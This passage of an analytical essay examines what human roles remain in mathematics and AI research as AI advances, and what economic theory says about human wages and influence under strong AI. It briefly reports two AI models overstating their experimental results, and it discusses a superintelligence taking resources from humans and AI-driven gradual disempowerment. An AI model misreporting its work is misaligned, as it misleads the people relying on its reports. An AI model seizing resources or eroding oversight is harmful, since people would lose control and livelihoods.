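These reactions are partly about jobs, and the number of jobs is a poor measure of contribution because universities could dismiss mathematicians who still had something to add or keep those who no longer did. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a more useful approach, which is to judge a paper by what remains after subtracting everything that standard AI tools could have reproduced. This is close to measuring the human marginal contribution. Guo expected the remainder to include choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts,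 organizing a theory and taking responsibility.

Guo wrote in August, and by November Alpöge was crediting Claude with the decisive observation in the Riemann proof. So people cannot count on keeping a role on this list just because it sounds creative. For each role, we need to know whether people still hold it because machines lack the ability or because people have the authority.

#### Creating concepts

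In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) argues that proofs were never the hardest part of mathematics. He says one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and inventing a language that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later took up that language in a 700-page book.

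This claim is about ability, so machines could prove it wrong. The strange new code in the Unique Games proof suggests that they can already invent mathematical objects to use in their own proofs. It is less clear whether they can invent definitions that others will want to use for decades, since such usefulness takes time to appear. Bessis published his essay in April, before any of the autumn's results.

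Experts' sense of what ought to be true is also less reliable than his story suggests. The matrix multiplication exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Over the years, colleagues had told Aaronson with extreme confidence that it was exactly 2. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that an OpenAI model proved in November that it is 9/4. Pagel lists two other conjectures that mathematicians widely expected to be true until AI disproved them this year. But nearly everyone was right about the Riemann hypothesis, and Aaronson and Ambainis were right about their own conjecture.

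#### Understanding and explaining

Bessis takes his motto from the geometer Bill Thurston, who wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) develop this idea by distinguishing two kinds of proof. A logical proof establishes that a statement is true, and a machine can check it without understanding anything. An intelligible proof lets people see why the statement is true and use the ideas elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without grasping its main ideas, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, which De Toffoli and Duede would call an answer but not yet a solution.

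Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving academic credit for compelling explanations, much as mathematicians have received it for proofs. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, criticizes OpenAI for neglecting explanation and argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps are new and give credit for the others.

If the product of mathematics is understanding, people will always matter to it as an audience, because nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. But an audience may contribute nothing to the explanations it receives. Producing them is a separate ability, and it isn't clear that machines lack it. Claude helped write the readable edition of the Riemann proof, and three AI systems helped with Rubinstein's guide.

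People still have an advantage in judging whether an explanation works, because they can tell whether they have understood it. They might also use what they learn to ask questions that a machine would not have generated. Those questions would contribute to further research, but this is still mostly a hope.

#### Deciding what mathematics is for

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that mathematicians used to have little need to debate which results were valuable, because a result counted if it solved a famously hard problem. Now that machines can produce proofs easily, someone has to decide openly which questions deserve attention. Braverman accepts the accusation that mathematicians are moving the goalposts and says that doing so is part of their job. Nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they lowered the price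 of gold after someone discovered how to make it.

Braverman says that machines can help people explore what is worthwhile but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*." This claim is about who has the authority to decide, so no improvement in AI could refute it, but it guarantees very little. A machine might predict better than people themselves which theorems they would come to value, and their decision would then add only approval. Their authority also depends on others respecting it, since a company with its own computers can pursue whatever problems it likes.

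His second argument, which does depend on ability, is that nobody can govern machines if everyone defers to them, so society needs many people who can reason mathematically. That would be a good reason to keep training mathematicians even if none of them ever proved another theorem.

#### Taking responsibility

Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which says that credit and responsibility should continue to belong to humans. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake.

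Machines can now do the first three, at least some of the time. They can't take responsibility in the usual sense, because they have no career or reputation to lose. Responsibility can be separated from the other work, as in the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, where AI wrote the paper and Turturean vouches for it. Companies assign credit differently. OpenAI lists only itself as author on its recent results, Anthropic lists Claude, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. People hold responsibility because institutions give it to them, and institutions could change their rules.

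### Tests of research judgment

Famous proofs are a selected sample because people rarely announce failed attempts. Several studies from 2026 instead gave AI systems fixed research tasks. All of these studies concern AI research, where experiments are quicker and cheaper than in biology or physics.

*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October, reports the result most favorable to machines. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not decide the outcome. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power for experiments.

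That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts only about three and a half months before reaching 2.3 times their efficiency. People often described choosing the next experiment as a matter of taste that machines would be slow to learn. Humans led on these tasks until around the middle of 2026.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) seems to show that humans were still better than AI at judging research proposals. It tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so there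 was no visible improvement on this test despite a year of rapid progress elsewhere.

With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. The best model's 60% is at the edge of that range, and small differences between models mean little. The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposals the experts preferred led to better research, so a machine with excellent but unusual judgment would score poorly.

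The two studies are compatible if machines are good at choosing steps toward a given goal but not at telling which goals experts would find promising. In *TasteVal*, the result soon shows whether an experiment was a good choice, and a model can learn from many such results, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research proposal was worthwhile. This explanation would fit King's view, in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), that people remain better at finding questions that are important and not merely tractable. That view is an expert's assessment, however, and neither study tested it directly.

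A third kind of test measures whether models can come up with a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI challenged models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

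The first two models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. Kirgis and colleagues found a related problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), when they gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

Two questions are too few for a general conclusion, and researchers might judge someone else's work on their own problem too harshly. But both studies suggest that people contributed by noticing when finished, plausible work did not establish what it was supposed to. Lean checks this automatically for mathematical proofs, which may help explain why machines advanced so much further in mathematics than in research without such a checker.

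### How the division of work changed within a year

In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At that time, the lab saw no significant speedup in its own AI progress. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

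Both statements could be true, since AI can speed up a project that people still direct. The 88% is also hard to interpret because it counts a brief correction the same as a week of design. It measures how often people were involved but not how much they improved the result.

Machines can now work for much longer without human involvement. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

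If an engineer has to give a machine a new instruction every hour, supervising it is a full-time job. If it needs one only every few days, the same engineer can direct many projects, so fewer people can do all the steering. Each instruction may become more valuable even though fewer are needed.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

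That is more than a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, although the professional's work was still better in most cases. The index compares machines with people but doesn't test them working together. A professional might need only a few minutes to repair the machine's work on some of the failed projects, while starting again might be quicker on others.

In 2026, human roles shrank most in finding proofs, checking their individual steps, writing code and choosing the next experiment toward a set goal. A machine can quickly check whether it has succeeded at each of these tasks. The human role in steering the AI also shrank, but unevenly. One prompt was enough for hundreds of problems, but the most famous problem took an expert weeks of repeated attempts.

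People's role in judging open-ended results and their responsibility for published work did not shrink as clearly. People also still supplied the problems. Every result in the table answered a question that someone had asked before the AI started work, in one case 167 years earlier.

Companies mostly gave their models lists of existing problems and did not ask them for new ones, so the fact that humans supplied the questions is weaker evidence of a lasting human advantage than it looks. Mathematicians accumulated their famous open questions over centuries, and machines are now solving them at 13 a year, much faster than before. As fewer remain, good new questions will become more valuable, and companies will have more reason to find out whether machines can produce them.

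## Whether human work keeps its value when machines are better at everything

If machines also learn to ask good new questions, people may eventually be worse than machines at every kind of mental work. Even then, human work could keep some value. Countries that are less productive in every industry still export goods. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817.

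### How a worse producer can still be useful

Suppose an AI system and a person each have ten hours, which they can spend on medical appointments or engineering designs.

| | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments per hour | 20 | 2 |
| Designs per hour | 10 | 0.1 |
| Designs given up for each appointment | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ten hours without trade | 20 appointments, 90 designs | 10 appointments, 0.5 designs |
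| Ten hours with trade | 20 appointments, 92.5 designs | 10 appointments, 2.5 designs |

The AI is better at both tasks, but in the time one appointment takes, it could produce half a design, while the person could produce only a twentieth of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in appointments. In the last row, the person spends all ten hours on appointments and sells ten of those appointments to the AI's owner for a quarter of a design each. Both sides have as many appointments as before and more designs.

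The person contributes here without knowing anything the AI doesn't know, just by saving it time. So a machine that dominates people at every task can still achieve more with them than without them. This depends on three conditions:

- AI capacity is scarce. If the owner could run another copy for almost nothing, holding appointments would not cost the AI any designs.
- Trading costs less than it gains. The two sides gain 4.5 designs in the example, which the AI could produce in 27 minutes. If it needed longer than that to instruct the person and check the results, trade would not be worthwhile.
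- People keep the food, land and energy they live on. Ricardo's arithmetic takes for granted that both sides continue to exist.

The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that AI needs computing power, which is always limited, and people don't. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour, but the owner of the computing power should still leave the medical work to the human, because using the AI for it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

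*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of strong AI. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues more specifically that the principle implies nothing about how many jobs there will be, how much they will pay or who will get the gains. Smith has since stressed, in a 2026 repost on his blog Noahpinion, that well-paid human work is possible but not guaranteed.

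### The ceiling on wages

If ten cents of computing can replace an hour of human work, a buyer who cares only about the result won't pay more than ten cents for that hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, but can't live on what it earns. More generally:

highest hourly wage = computing needed to replace an hour of work × price of that computing

Nobody knows how high this ceiling on wages would be. Suppose a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, and that replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does. The ceiling is then $20 an hour if a brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, and $2,000 if it does 10¹⁸. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the ceiling would fall to between two cents and $2.

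Smith argues that comparative advantage would still matter if computing were abundant. As AI makes society richer, he expects people to spend more on what AI does best, which would raise the cost of using it for anything else. The price of computing does depend on its most valuable uses, but it need not keep rising, because each additional chip goes to a less valuable use than the last. If supply grows faster than demand, the price falls, and so does the ceiling on human wages.

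### Work the economy needs in order to grow

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen in the long run if AI could do every job with a finite amount of computing and the supply of computing grew without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, so the economy can't keep growing unless this work expands too or its value rises without limit. Examples include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining security. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics, is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it.

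Restrepo concludes that AI will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, even though Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest that AI should do some of it and leave the rest to people. If AI produced all the energy and people produced all the food, growth in computing would make energy plentiful while the supply of food stayed the same. Extra food would then be worth far more than extra energy, so owners of computing power would move some of it into food production.

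This changes how people's work adds to output. Suppose output is at first √(Q × L), where Q is computing and L is the number of workers. With 100 of each, output is 100 and one more worker adds about 0.5. If computing rises to 10,000, one more worker adds about 5, so growth in computing raises wages. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, the formula becomes:

output = A × (Q + c × L)

Here c is the amount of computing that one worker replaces, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Each worker now adds A × c, however large Q is.

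Labor's share of income therefore approaches zero. By Restrepo's figures, all human brains together do about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second. The world's computers could do about 10²¹ in 2023, so brains still accounted for nearly all of the combined total. But he cites an estimate that computers could eventually do 10⁵⁴.

A tiny share of total income can still be a good income. If total income rises from 100 to a million while wages rise from 60 to 120, labor's share falls from 60% to 0.012%, but workers earn twice as much. In a version of Restrepo's model in which AI also does scientific research, better technology makes each unit of computing more productive. Wages depend on the value of the computing needed to do the same work, so they rise without limit even as labor's share approaches zero.

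Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their pre-AGI level, because if they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This applies to workers as a group, so individual workers could still earn less than before. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy and AI's owners can outbid the workers for it.

Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's view as a prediction that AI won't replace most human work because most of it isn't important enough. In the paper, Restrepo only calls this an "intriguing possibility." If people keep a job because computing power has better uses, the job won't necessarily pay well, since its wage stays below what it would cost to replace the worker.

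Two replies question the assumption that AI could do every job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people "will indeed be missed," because someone has to choose goals, verify results and accept liability, and that growth will be limited by how much people can verify. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labor would remain necessary if AI could never do some essential physical task. Both arguments hold if there are necessary tasks that AI can never do, but verification is probably not one of them. The proof checker Lean already checks proofs that no person has read, and better AI may learn to check other kinds of work.

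### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages may rise for years before they fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power they require. As computing power grows, machines can do harder tasks. This raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by pushing workers into the shrinking set of tasks that only people can do.

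At first the gain in productivity is larger. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital, such as machines and buildings, as labor. Total wages rise steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. People are still needed for the remaining tasks, but so many workers compete for so few tasks that they lose their bargaining power.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

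| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never the hardest ones | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

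In the last scenario, wages recover because investors eventually build enough machines to make human labor scarce again.

These collapses can be consistent with Restrepo's claim that total wages can't fall below their earlier level, because the two models start from different points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, while Korinek and Suh start from an economy like today's, in which machines already do much of the work and make workers more valuable. With their starting values, full automation lowers the wage by 64%, from about 1.40 to 0.50. But 0.50 is also what workers in their model would earn without any machines. Restrepo's guarantee could therefore hold while most people became much poorer than they are now.

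Other forces in Korinek and Suh's model could change these results. If land or minerals limit growth, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always remain too hard for machines. If AI speeds up research, wages can rise again after a collapse. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation, but would eventually sacrifice almost all of the output the economy could have had. Sharing some of that output would then cost much less than protecting jobs.

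### When the slowest task limits everything

Other economists think that the tasks machines can't do will matter more than the ones they can. One weak part can make a whole system fail, as in 1986, when the failure of one rubber seal was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

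Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much this limits growth. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which means tasks are hard to substitute for one another. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly half of what workers now do, would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on σ. Output would rise by 50% at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. As with Amdahl's law, this limit applies only until someone speeds up the remaining tasks.

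In the long run, the outcome depends on whether machines take over the last few tasks. If they do, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, output with σ at 0.3 becomes only about 3.6 times as large, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In that case labor's share of income approaches 100%, because only human work is still scarce.

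We can't tell from today's economic data which of these will happen. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues past trends, growth is almost identical in both cases for about 75 years. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Both simulations rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over each year, which the researchers call a "heroic measurement."

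Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously economists take weak links. The blog Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will limit growth after 2030 but predicts that most of them will be things like energy, not human labor. People might keep jobs such as caring for dementia patients, but the industries that expand AI wouldn't need them.

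Carers' share of income could vary greatly depending on whether care is an essential task, even if machines' abilities are the same. Jones and Tonetti list helping a confused patient through the night as a task that people may do for decades. Their model treats every task as essential, so if care were the last human task, carers would receive nearly all income. If care is supplementary, as Restrepo thinks some socially intensive work may be, the economy can grow without it and carers' share of income approaches zero.

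### What happened to horses

Horses could still pull loads after cars and trucks arrived, but comparative advantage did not stop their numbers from falling sharply. Noahpinion explains that feed became cheaper, but horses also needed city land and human care, which people could use more profitably for other things. In an economy with advanced AI, people and machines could compete for energy. If AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might not be able to afford food.

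Yudkowsky applies similar reasoning to a superintelligence with goals of its own. It might not spare Earth's sunlight, even though it would lose almost nothing by doing so, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Similarly, a billionaire could easily afford to give $77 to any particular stranger, but usually doesn't. Offering to trade wouldn't solve the problem either, because people would have to produce something worth more to the machine than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. Ricardo's principle shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but the stronger side might do better still by taking what the weaker side has.

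This is a good reason not to rely on trade for protection from a machine that can take what it wants and doesn't care about people, but it isn't evidence that anyone will build one. It also weakens a common use of the ant comparison. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* suggests that Restrepo's paper could be seen as a formal version of the argument that a superintelligence would trade with people as people might trade with ants. But Restrepo's model assumes that people keep their property and can sell their work freely.

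The main economic difference between people and horses is that people can own property. Suppose the land and energy that keep one person alive could earn $50 a day in a data center, while the person's work earns $10. Someone who has to rent those resources can't afford them, but an owner can live on them however little the work pays, as long as the law protects the property.

Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, and now favors laws to stop data centers from using too much land and energy. Such laws would also keep computing scarce and so raise the wage ceiling, but they would limit how much wealth AI could produce.

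### Work that people want from other people

The ceiling on wages applies only if buyers don't care who does the work. Chess fans follow Magnus Carlsen's games even though Stockfish would almost never lose to him, because they want to see what a person can do. A cheaper or better engine can't replace him. Some patients similarly want care from someone who chooses to spend time with them. Laws can also reserve work for people, for example by requiring a human judge or a doctor who is liable for mistakes.

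Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society could automate but chooses not to, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything. But Korinek and Suh also say these jobs may not last, because it may become hard to justify keeping human judges if machines are demonstrably fairer, and people may eventually be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

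Restrepo doubts that the human touch matters as much as people say. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. Probably very few people would. But people buy medical care for its result, whereas in sport they pay partly for who is competing. A motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, but nobody thinks it should win the 100 meters. Demand for human work is therefore likely to last longest where being human is part of the product, and to be less secure where customers mainly want a result, such as getting well or winning a lawsuit.

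Customers also need money to pay for human work. If a few owners of computing power received most of the income, the number of paid carers and performers would depend largely on what those owners wanted to buy or how much they shared.

Work reserved for humans by preference or by law can preserve people's incomes and sense of purpose, but it isn't evidence that human intelligence will still matter. Runners aren't valued for being cleverer than machines, and a judge who is legally required to sign every ruling might earn a good salary without ever changing one.

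### Whether institutions would still serve people

Losing economic value could also cost people their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because economies and governments need their labor and cooperation. A state that gets its revenue from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but it would have much less reason to represent its citizens if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

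Companies that let AI make decisions could outcompete those that keep close human oversight. They could then spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect human jobs. This would not require an AI takeover or even a sudden jump in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions and control a growing share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outcompete them for land, energy and materials. Wages could be high in the first outcome, so rising living standards would not prove that people were still in charge.

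One objection is that people could keep control as owners and voters even if nobody needed their work. Retired people already live on savings and pensions that others honor. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns widely. A legal right to part of AI's profits would make every citizen an owner, which would give institutions a reason to heed people's wishes.

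Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people wealthy, but they doubt it would keep owners in control, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee. Property also depends on someone enforcing it. Governments that seized property have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. If machines did that work, ownership and the vote would lose this protection. Pensions are only partial evidence against this worry, because retired people can vote, and most workers have parents to support and expect to retire themselves.

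*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption could be wrong, because AI companies now depend on customers with incomes, permission to build and political stability, and a large loss of jobs could threaten all three. People might then be able to slow AI progress while they still had the power to do so.

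Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough test, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Several are autocracies, as the theory predicts. Norway, which saves much of its oil income in a public fund, is a democracy, but it was already a stable one when it found oil in 1969, and its government still needs Norwegian workers, soldiers and officials. Its example suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a new source of wealth, but no country has yet tested whether they could survive if the government didn't need people's work at all.
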